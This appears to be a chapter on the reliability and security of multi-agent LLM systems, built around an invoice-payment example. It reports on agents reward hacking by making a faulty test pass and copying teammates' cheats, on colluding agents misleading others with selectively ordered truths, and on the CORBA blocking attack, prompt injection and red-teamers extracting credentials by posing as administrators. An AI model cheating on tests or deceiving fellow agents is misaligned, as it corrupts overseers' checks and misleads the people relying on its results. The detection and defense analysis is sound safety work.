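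The choice of model can matter more than the network's shape. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested agents with harmful requests rather than false claims. Qwen3-VL behaved harmfully most often in a star, at 37% compared with 20% to 21% in chains and meshes, while Llama 70B did so most often in a mesh. GPT-5.4's rate was no higher than 3% in any shape.

The most consistent finding is that a faulty central agent is dangerous. Chataigner and colleagues found that a bad answer from the central agent in a star network changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions with Qwen3-8B, while bad answers from one to three outer agents barely affected the final result. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that prominent agents spread true information when they are reliable and invented information when they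 are not. The invoice company's money for extra checks is therefore best spent on the orchestrator.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also copy one another's methods, including forbidden ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. The study counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

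In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". The table shows how often agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team and no record | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
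| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat, with a teammate's warning in the chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

An accepted cheat seems to show agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Agents copied the same code more often when the record said "accepted", which suggests that they took the label as permission. But a third of the agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost certainly rejected, perhaps because it was the only code they had seen pass the test.

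The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). Clearing an agent's conversation between tasks may therefore limit the cheating.

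To study spread on a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating after three rounds. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the outcome depends heavily on the task.

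The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in the one that produced the 33% and 94% figures, every entry in the record came from a working teammate. That experiment needed only a faulty test, a rule that passing work is accepted, and a shared record. The invoice company could easily have all three. Suppose its program rejects any invoice without an order number, and an agent gets a genuine invoice through by copying a number from an old order. The record shows that the payment succeeded, so other agents copy old numbers too. Soon an order number no longer proves that an invoice matches a real order, although every agent was only trying to get its work accepted.

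Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

### Contagious blocking

Agents can also fail from overload, even if everything they say is true. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, explains that cascading failures grow through positive feedback. Suppose four servers share the work of the model gateway, each at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other three must run at 107%. They slow down or fail too, which further increases the load on any still running.

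An attacker can overload agents with a self-copying instruction that only creates useless work. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction that an agent feeds back to itself indefinitely and passes to its neighbors. The agent stays blocked, and every agent it can reach may become blocked too.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack in AutoGen and Camel with four models from 2024 or earlier. When all agents shared one conversation, the attack blocked 63% to 100% of agents in groups of three and 30% to 92% in groups of ten. When agents were connected in chains, cycles, trees, stars or random networks, it blocked 57% to 98%. It peaked fastest in stars, after about four turns, compared with about six in chains. As with other attacks tested on older models, the rates would probably be lower on current ones.

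A monitor based on GPT-4o stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks, but its instructions emphasized violence and pornography, which a request to repeat something does not contain. An ordinary program that counts near-identical messages might do better, though the researchers did not try one.

### How one request becomes 64 calls

Overload can also come from retries meant to make software reliable. Suppose the bank's payment system is too busy to respond. The bank's tool server tries four times, then reports a failure to the payments agent. The payments agent calls the tool server up to four times in total, which makes up to 16 calls to the payment system. The orchestrator also calls the payments agent up to four times, so one request from the clerk can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to a system that was already overloaded.

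The maximum number of calls is the number of attempts per layer raised to the power of the number of layers. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the example of three attempts in each of three layers, which makes 27 calls, and attributes the growth to services that treat each retry in isolation. With agents, the number of layers is harder to know, because a model that reads an error message may retry the call or have another agent retry it, even if no developer wrote a retry rule. Each new attempt also sends the whole conversation to the model again, which increases the gateway's load and the cost.

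### Timeouts, budgets and circuit breakers

A timeout limits how long a program waits for a response. Without one, a slow bank could leave every payments task waiting and occupying memory. The limit should cover the whole request. If the clerk's request has 60 seconds and the orchestrator has used 45, the payments agent should get 15 seconds, since any later answer would be useless.

A timeout doesn't show whether the bank made the payment. Retrying is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The company can arrange this by sending the same payment identifier with every attempt, provided the bank doesn't process the same identifier twice.

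Agents should also spread out their retries. With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait, so ten temporary agents that failed together do not all retry at the same moment.

The simplest way to prevent multiplication is to let only one layer retry. AWS's design guidance, *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), suggests zero or one retry in the lower layers and leaving the rest to the layers above. If only the orchestrator retries, the 64 calls become four. A retry budget, as *The Retry Budget Pattern* (Chanda, 2026) describes it, caps total retries across many requests at a fraction of real traffic. With a cap of 10%, 1,000 requests can produce at most 100 retries, however many requests fail.

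A circuit breaker goes further and stops calls to a failing service. After perhaps five failures in a row, it "opens" and rejects every new call immediately. After perhaps 30 seconds, it lets one trial call through. Normal traffic resumes if that call succeeds; otherwise the wait starts again. This gives the failing service time to recover and lets callers switch to an alternative without delay. If the breaker for the supplier checker opens, the invoice company should hold the affected payments, as it would for any missing verdict. The breaker should also count failures separately for each caller where possible. Otherwise, an attacker could send bad requests until the breaker cuts off everyone.

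None of these controls would stop CORBA or two agents endlessly refining each other's answers, because every call succeeds. Those loops need a limit on the whole task, such as 50 model calls, 20 handoffs or two euros. A program outside the models has to keep a single count for all the agents working on the task. A limit that is too low will interrupt long but legitimate work, so when the limit is reached, the program should save the agents' work and ask the clerk whether to continue.

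A circuit breaker also cannot detect a wrong answer. A supplier checker that approves every company within a second looks perfectly healthy to it.

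## Many agents failing at once from a shared cause

The invoice company could guard against an error-prone supplier checker by adding two more and comparing their verdicts. This works only if the three don't fail together. If they all run on the same model or look suppliers up in the same register, one fault can make all three return the same wrong verdict.

That would be a common-cause failure. A cascading failure travels along links, so checking a message or cutting a connection can stop it, but the three checkers may have no links to each other. To reduce the risk, the company has to find out what the checkers share and change it for at least one of them.

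A single incident can be both a cascade and a common-cause failure. In October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, disrupted much of Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia. Amazon attributed the fault to a race condition (an error that appears only when processes run in a particular order) in the system that manages the database's network addresses (InfoQ, 2025). Programs could no longer find DynamoDB, and services that depend on it then failed, including the one that starts new virtual machines. The failure spread as a cascade inside Amazon and was a common cause of disruption for customers who had nothing in common except that cloud region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database's own errors lasted less than three hours, but the whole event lasted more than 14.

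### Six services that must all work

To pay an invoice, the company needs the model provider, the model gateway, the memory store, the document converter, the supplier checker and the bank. Suppose each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently. The chance that all six are working at a given moment is 0.995^6, or about 97%. In a 30-day month, each service is down for 3.6 hours, but the company cannot pay invoices for a total of about 21 hours.

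A chain of services that must all work has less downtime when their failures coincide, although it is easy to assume the opposite. If a single cloud caused every outage, all six services would go down at the same moments, and the company would lose only 3.6 hours.

Backups are less effective when they can fail from the same cause as the system they back up. If two model providers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about a minute a month. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, that rises to about 22 minutes. Almost all of that time comes from the shared cause, so adding a third provider with the same dependency would barely help.

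### How often AI services fail

The network-testing company Ookla counted six major disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

A disruption day was one on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of problem reports, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. The reports came from American users of Downdetector, a website where people report outages, and their number depends on a service's popularity as well as its reliability. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so some of its increase probably reflects new users. Without Claude, the increase is much smaller,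 from at most six disruption days across the other three services in early 2025 to 12 in early 2026. Ookla added up each service's days separately, so the total doesn't show how often several services failed together.

An outage at one provider can stop a system whose agents all depend on it. On June 2, 2026, Claude's website, programming interface and coding tool all had elevated error rates for nearly six hours. The status log, copied in Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), records that Anthropic had identified the problem after 35 minutes, but not what the problem was. If Anthropic had been the provider for the invoice company's system, all four agents could have stalled that morning, including the one that belongs to another firm.

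Products from the same provider may also share hidden components. In one incident, OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT, its API and the coding tool Codex at the same time by making an incompatible configuration update to an internal service that handled authentication and other functions.

### When rival providers fail together

On September 3, 2026, three competing providers had problems on the same morning. The table combines times and explanations from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status log.

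| Provider | Disruption, Pacific time | The provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6:26 to 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | About 6:30 to 10 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing center |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |

The first two outages may have been connected. SpaceXAI apologized to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, and Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centers. But Anthropic had not linked its problems to Memphis, and Xinhua reported that public information did not confirm a common cause for the three outages. A failure at a major cloud provider or at the network company Cloudflare looks unlikely. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*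 found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare said its services were running normally.

Some people on X suggested that users had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it when Claude and Grok failed. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later, which fits this theory, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. If the theory were right, the failure would have spread to ChatGPT through customers, even though the companies' systems were not directly connected.

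On November 18, 2025, a Cloudflare outage disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in its database permissions, not an attack. The change made the database write duplicate entries into a file used to detect automated visitors. The file doubled in size, and much of Cloudflare's network began to fail. A company that used one assistant as the backup for the other could have lost both, even though they come from different developers.

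A protective system can be the shared cause of many failures. On July 23, 2026, routine maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers accidentally removed network routes, and several OpenAI products began returning errors. OpenAI (2026) explains that service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defense against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, started dropping traffic across more regions and caused a second wave of errors.

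### When checkers share a model

Outages are at least easy to notice. A shared weakness in a model can go unnoticed because every agent keeps working.

Suppose each of the three supplier checkers misses 10% of fraudulent suppliers, and the company blocks a payment if any of them objects. If the misses are independent, a fraudulent supplier gets past all three 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses come from a common cause, such as a kind of forged document that their shared model always accepts. Then 2% of fraudulent suppliers get past all three for that reason. The remaining misses are independent and add 0.08³, or about 0.05%, so the total is about 2%, 20 times the rate when all misses are independent.

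Adding more checkers of the same kind would not help much. Ten of them would still miss the 2%, and each one adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of honest suppliers, and these mistakes are independent, three checkers together would block about 14% of them.

Using different models should reduce the risk of shared failures, but experiments differ on how much. Both the mind viruses and the copied cheating affected some developers' models much more than others, which suggests that mixing developers gives real protection. However, an attacker who knows which models the company uses can design one attack that works against all of them, as Agent Smith demonstrated with two models.

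These results don't show what fraction of misses different models share, so the fifth in the example is only an illustration. The company could test its own system by giving all three checkers the same set of known frauds and calculating the fraction that all three miss. If that fraction is well above the product of their separate miss rates, the misses are correlated, which the company couldn't tell from each checker's average accuracy.

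### Voting and the one-third rule

The company might let its checkers vote instead of giving each one a veto. Computer scientists have long studied how a group can agree when some members are unreliable. In the worst case, a member has a Byzantine fault, which means it may do anything, including telling different members different things. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

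The classical condition is that fewer than a third of the agents may be faulty, so seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones but not three. Suppose there are n agents, of which up to f may be faulty, and messages can take any length of time to arrive. The faulty agents may never reply, so the others have to decide after hearing from n − f. But the missing replies may belong to honest agents who are merely slow, and all f faulty agents may be among those who replied. That could leave only n − 2f honest replies, which must still outnumber the f false ones. So n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be greater than 3f.

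When two of seven agents are faulty, the group waits for five replies, at least three of which are honest. When three are faulty, it can wait for only four replies, and three of those may be false. As Yang and colleagues put it, the classical guarantee then no longer applies, though the group may still reach the right decision.

The rule applies to agents that must agree among themselves. If the company collects every vote with its own trusted program, a simple majority is enough. Three faulty checkers out of seven would be outvoted, provided the other four all gave the right answer.

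That proviso matters more for language models than for the computers in the classical theory. In that theory, an agent is honest if it follows the rules, and honest agents are guaranteed to agree. Seven agents that follow the rules but make the same mistake will therefore agree on a wrong answer. For the company's purposes, all seven are then faulty, which exceeds the limit of two.

### Extra identities and hidden coordination

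An attacker can also exceed the limit by adding members. Suppose two of seven checkers are dishonest, which the group can tolerate. If their owner registers two more under new names, four of the nine members are dishonest, but the group can still tolerate only two. Publishing another Agent Card costs almost nothing, so a vote needs rules about who may join and proof that separate names belong to separate firms.

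The classical guarantee already assumes that the faulty agents conspire, so collusion alone doesn't break it. But the company may not know how many agents are faulty. Yang and colleagues note that compromised agents can hide their coordination in messages that look normal and follow the protocol, so a filter that reads the messages cannot establish that two agents are independent. It can also be hard to tell whether agents agree because they are colluding or because they use the same model, prompt or source.

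One dishonest agent can also change the votes of honest ones if the agents discuss a question before voting. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups whose members each held part of the evidence. One agent either told the truth or deceived the others, and its own vote was not counted. The deceiver still changed the outcome by leading some members to a false answer and making others less certain, so treating it as one bad vote would have underestimated its influence. The company should therefore record each checker's verdict before the checkers see one another's, although this prevents them from combining what they know.

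### Misleading agreement from true statements

A shared source can mislead agents even if everything in it is true. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which colluding agents publish only accurate fragments, selecting and ordering them to suggest something false.

Three agents prepare the material. The first writes a story that favors the false conclusion, using only facts from a given pool and vague wording where that helps. The second cuts the story into separate posts and orders them so that unrelated events seem to cause one another. The third plays the victim, rejecting any draft that contains a false statement and sending back drafts that aren't convincing enough. Accounts under different names then publish the posts, so they look like reports from unconnected people.

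Each victim is an honest agent that reads the posts along with ordinary ones and writes an analysis. Another agent, the judge, reads several victims' analyses and decides what happened. The victims have all read the same posts, though they have not conspired and may not know of each other.

Hu and colleagues tested 14 model families with material from real rumors. The attack succeeded in up to 74.4% of cases against proprietary models and 70.6% against open ones, and the false conclusions deceived judges more than 60% of the time. Reasoning models were more susceptible, perhaps because they do more to connect the fragments. The rates might be lower for an invented story about a supplier, since people have already found the real rumors plausible.

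At such rates, majority voting would make a wrong result more likely even if the agents' errors were independent. If each of three agents has a 70% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 78%.

Bayes' rule shows how the victims can be badly wrong without believing any false statement, if they misjudge how much evidence a set of posts provides. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier has changed banks, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then sees three posts, each three times as likely to appear if the change is real. If the posts are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, giving 27 to 9, or a probability of 75%. If all three repeat one person's observation, they count only once, and the probability is 25%. If a fraudster would have published them whether or not the supplier had changed banks, they are not evidence, and the probability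 stays at 10%.

Fact-checking each post would not help, because each is true. A follow-up study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), includes a monitor with a stricter test, which requires at least one accurate post to make the conclusion necessarily true by itself. Conclusions that rest only on how the posts fit together fail this test, but so do sound conclusions that need two facts from two places, which analysts routinely draw. The test is better suited to a few risky decisions, such as changing a supplier's bank account, than to everything an agent reads.

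The company could also count sources instead of agents. Three checkers that all rely on the same web search give the company only one piece of evidence. It would learn more if one searched an official register, another looked at past payments, and the clerk called the supplier at a number already on file.

### A second provider or a different model

The usual answer to outages is a second model provider. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, recommended to ITPro that companies use several models, prepare fallback workflows and map the infrastructure beneath their providers. The mapping is easy to neglect. On September 3, a company with Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup would have had problems with both for more than two and a half hours. The invoice company reaches its provider through a rented gateway, so a second provider behind the same gateway would not help if the gateway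 failed.

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, is cautious about switching models automatically. Two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so the company has to test its whole system with each model and retest whenever either changes. Thoughtworks suggests that using another host for the same model may avoid some of this work. The agents' behavior then stays closer to what the company has tested, but the model's weaknesses remain, so a second host protects against outages but not against shared errors. A smaller model from the same provider could also serve as a backup, since Anthropic's list of affected models on September 3 contained only Mythos, Fable and Opus models.

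Switching to a backup provider also creates security problems. The company needs a second set of credentials, which someone can steal, and a second provider sees its invoices. If one gateway holds both sets of credentials, a malicious software release like those of LiteLLM can steal both. The backup model may also be less resistant to attacks. In tests of altered Agent Cards by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the weakest judge caught only about a third as many altered cards as the best. An attacker who can overload the main provider's connection could force the company onto a weaker backup model and then send the fraudulent invoice.

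The switching mechanism can also fail. During the Amazon outage, newly started machines failed their health checks because their network settings arrived late. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* (2025) reports that Amazon turned off some automatic failovers to stabilize the system. A company that switches models after the first few errors could similarly move back and forth between two struggling providers, adding to the load from retries.

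These objections matter more for some tasks than for others. The mail-reading agent can switch to the backup model automatically for routine sorting, because misreading a newsletter does little harm. The payments agent should switch only to a model that has passed the same security tests as the original, and perhaps only after the clerk agrees.

### Working without a model, or stopping

Some work can continue without any model. Thoughtworks gives the example of a search feature that falls back to plain keyword matching when the model fails. At the invoice company, an ordinary program could read invoices that arrive in a structured format and match them to approved orders and accounts, and the clerk could pay urgent bills through the bank's website. These fallbacks have different weaknesses from a language model, so they help with shared model errors as well as outages. But the program handles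 fewer kinds of invoice, and the clerk has to stay in practice and have a login that doesn't depend on the agents.

For everything else, the safest response is often to stop. The orchestrator's program would start no new payments, save the state of each task, and sort the payments already in progress into sent, not sent and unknown. Before resuming, it would check the unknown payments with the bank, since a different model continuing a half-finished conversation might otherwise order the same payment again. It would also release the waiting invoices gradually to avoid overloading a provider that has just recovered.

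Stopping does the company little harm if most invoices are due in 30 days. In other systems, such as one that schedules ambulances, stopping may be the most dangerous choice, so the operator needs a fallback that people can run by hand. The company also has to know that something is wrong before it can stop. An outage is easy to notice, but there is no sign of a fault when three checkers agree on a false verdict, so the company has to keep testing the checkers with suppliers it knows to be fraudulent.

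## Detecting, containing and repairing a compromise

Testing with known frauds can show the invoice company that its checkers are faulty, but not whether someone is attacking the system now. The company also has to notice a live attack, limit the damage and repair whatever the attacker changed. Yang and colleagues ask five questions about any defense: which attack path it blocks, what it observes, what it can change and when, what it has to trust, and what it can repair.

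### Blocking every route to a harm

Suppose hidden text in an e-mail gives the mail-reading agent a false account number for a supplier. The agent can pass the number to the payments agent through the orchestrator or by saving it in the memory store. A filter on messages between agents covers only the first route. Yang and colleagues point out that blocking one step does not give end-to-end protection while another route to the same harm stays open.

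Working backward from the harm helps defenders choose controls. Both routes end in a bank transfer, so the bank's list of approved accounts covers them, along with any other route to a transfer that nobody has thought of. But the list doesn't help if the hidden text makes the mail-reading agent send the company's invoices to a stranger. Leaking invoices is a separate harm that can happen by other routes, so it needs its own control.

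### Detecting attacks from the messages

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early detector that examines the whole network of agents instead of single messages. After each round of conversation, a program converts every agent's text, and the messages on every link, into lists of numbers like those a memory store uses for retrieval. A graph neural network, a model for data about connected things, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it, then estimates the probability that an attacker has compromised that agent. The program cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents, so the others no longer receive their messages.

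The researchers trained the detector on runs in which they had labeled the attackers. In the tests, some agents spread false answers to quiz questions, passed on malicious tool instructions, or repeated claims from a poisoned memory. The table shows, for star networks, the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers.

| Model and attack | At the start | After three rounds, no defense | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
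|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, false answers (CSQA) | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, false answers (CSQA) | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool attack | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attack | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, poisoned memory | 10.5% | 13.8% | 11.4% |

In most of these cases, G-Safeguard kept the damage close to its starting level. It stopped the spread but did not repair the agents that had already gone wrong. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the result was worse than with no defense. A detector trained on networks of eight agents also worked on larger ones, reducing the share from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65 agents.

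Few companies have labeled examples of attacks on their own agents, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only on normal conversations. The detector represents each agent with numbers derived from its own text, the average for its neighbors and the average for the whole system. To imitate attacks, the researchers added random noise to some agents' numbers, then trained the detector to place normal agents close together and altered agents far from them. In use, the agent least similar to the others gets the highest risk score.

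BlindGuard had a 60% to 94% chance of scoring a compromised agent higher than a healthy one, depending on the attack and the network. Guessing would give 50%. G-Safeguard achieved 94% to 100% on kinds of attack it had trained on. On a kind it had not trained on, G-Safeguard fell to between 60% and 64%, while BlindGuard achieved 73% to 79%.

These tests provide little evidence about false alarms. Attackers controlled exactly three agents in every test, and BlindGuard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. On a healthy system, the same rule would cut off three uncompromised agents.

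*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors, including both of these, on agents running on five models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The agents solved escape-room puzzles and the detectors had to find the steps that went wrong, so the results concern the agents' own mistakes, not attacks. On the same measure, G-Safeguard scored 83% with fully labeled training data. XGBoost, a general-purpose method that ignores the network, scored 88%. No detector trained only on normal steps scored above 70%.

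Ma and colleagues found that the first error in a series was slightly harder to detect than a similar error on its own, while errors in the middle of the series were easier to detect. A company that waits for a clear signal may therefore have to repair several agents by the time it sees one.

A detector of unusual text may miss a false account number, because a message with an account ending in 77 looks as normal as one with an account ending in 31. The company needs to check the number against other evidence, such as past payments.

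### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard judge an agent by what it has already written, so it may have leaked a password before they flag it. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) checks each message before the receiving agent gets it. A neural network estimates how the message would affect all the agents over a few rounds, without running their language models. A second network, trained to reconstruct the agents' states in normal runs, then reconstructs the estimated states. It reconstructs unfamiliar states poorly, so a large error marks the message as suspicious. The alarm threshold is the median error in normal runs plus about 4.4 times the median distance of those errors from that median.

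SAIGuard blocks a suspicious message that comes from outside. If someone has altered a healthy agent's message on the way, SAIGuard discards it and asks the agent to write it again. This is less disruptive than isolating an agent. At the invoice company, for example, isolating the orchestrator would stop every payment.

Shi and colleagues compared several defenses in systems of eight agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini by default. One defense, XG-Guard, comes from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) and examines individual words as well as whole messages. The table shows average attack success rates across four network shapes.

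| Defense | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Poisoned memory | Intercepted messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% | 20.3% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Most of SAIGuard's advantage is on poisoned memory and tool attacks, and it barely beats XG-Guard on prompt injection. It also had some help, because when it detected a malicious prompt in an agent, the program replaced the prompt with a benign one. A company can do this only if it knows what the agent should have received.

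### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the company's agents exchange 10,000 messages a month, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only 16% of the 590 alarms are real, and five malicious messages go undetected. If the clerk spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 49 hours. If only ten of the 10,000 messages were malicious, fewer than 2% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

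This is known as the base-rate problem, and it makes detectors look better in tests than they would in practice. On poisoned memory, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of malicious messages, and 98.4% of its alarms were real. But attacks were very common in these tests, with three in each system of eight agents. If three in eight messages were malicious, the figures imply that SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. On the company's 10,000 messages, it would then raise about 99 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about half its alarms would be false.

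Other detectors have much higher false-alarm rates. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. For conventional security alerts, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that fixed attack signatures found 73% of attacks in ten test environments but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that combined alerts about connected identities found 98% of the attacks that crossed several layers of a system. But its detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on ten new kinds of attack that the researchers wrote after tuning it.

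A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and the company acts only when both raise an alarm, about 90 true alarms and 25 false ones remain. The company also misses five more attacks than it would with one detector.

### Choosing which links to protect first

Monitoring only the most important links is another way to reduce false alarms, and it also reduces cost and delay. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks links by how much harm a false message on each could do. Six of its eight measurements describe the network's layout, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents use a link and whether any other route exists. The other two measure how far accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the link is removed or its messages are replaced with empty filler. MESA averages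 each link's rank across the eight measurements, so it needs no records of past attacks.

The researchers tested the rankings on a simulated customer-service team with separate agents for customers, records, policy, transactions and supervision. They replaced the messages on one link at a time with plausible false information. The 10% of links that MESA ranked highest accounted for 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random and 39.6% for the best possible choice.

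They then added a detector that checks a message's claims against the receiver's other evidence.

| Links with a detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring only what MESA chose worked nearly as well as monitoring everything, and interfered less with ordinary work. But the detector missed about two thirds of the attacks even when it read every message, so a better ranking would not have caught those attacks.

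Attackers can also adapt by avoiding protected links. In tests on sparse networks, the defender protected two links and the attacker altered messages on three. The attack succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker chose the three top-ranked links, but 58.3% when the attacker knew which two were protected and avoided them. Choosing the two protected links at random from the top four before each run lowered the informed attacker's success rate to 47.8%, but raised the rate for attacks on the three top-ranked links to 12.8%. The company should therefore keep its ranking secret and vary which links it protects, though neither measure is a strong defense.

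The ranking is most useful where each agent has information that the others lack, as at the invoice company. Li and colleagues found that compromising links deep inside the system did the most damage, but those links were the hardest for an attacker to reach. Among the easier targets, database reports were more dangerous than customers' messages because other agents treated the reports as facts. By that logic, the company should check supplier records from the memory store before it checks the wording of e-mails.

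### Limits outside the model

A defense can also limit the damage without detecting a compromise. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, learned from six months of testing agents in 2026. The team kept finding the same four failures: people could use agents they should not have had access to, agents could run arbitrary code, nothing limited outbound connections, and agents could read passwords and keys as plain text.

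Weak access control was the most common problem. Several agents held one person's credentials but took instructions from anyone on the internal network. NVIDIA recommends that an agent take instructions only from listed users and have no more permissions than the person instructing it. At the invoice company, an employee who cannot approve payments should not be able to make one by writing to the orchestrator.

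A sandbox limits which files and programs an agent can reach. It protects better than a list of permitted commands, which attackers can get around with test runners, package installers, git and find. An agent that can only write files may still be dangerous if another program later executes them. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system let the agent write only to a folder from which nothing can run. These measures don't restrict the tools an agent is supposed to use, so a payments agent can still pay the wrong account even in a perfect sandbox.

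A firewall with a default-deny rule for outbound connections blocks every destination not on a short list. The payments agent might need only the model gateway, the memory store and the bank's tool server. Malware on its machine then could not send stolen keys to an unknown address or open a connection for the attacker to type commands through. NVIDIA's testers found that such limits forced them to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. They could still get some agents to reveal credentials in the chat, which is another reason to keep secrets in a vault. The mail-reading agent also needs another control, because the company cannot block the mail server the agent uses to answer suppliers.

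Instructions to behave safely, and second models that review an agent's actions, gave much less protection. The testers often succeeded by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system, and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so its account shows which failures recur but not how common they are. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, because one of the two sandboxes it names, OpenShell, is its own product. The case for sandboxes does not depend on OpenShell, since the AgentWorm experiments on OpenClaw supported it with a different sandbox.

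### Human approval of irreversible actions

A person should approve actions that the company cannot undo. If the clerk had to approve all 300 invoices at the end of the month, they would soon approve them out of habit. If 290 of them are payable to accounts that the company has paid before, the clerk can concentrate on the other ten.

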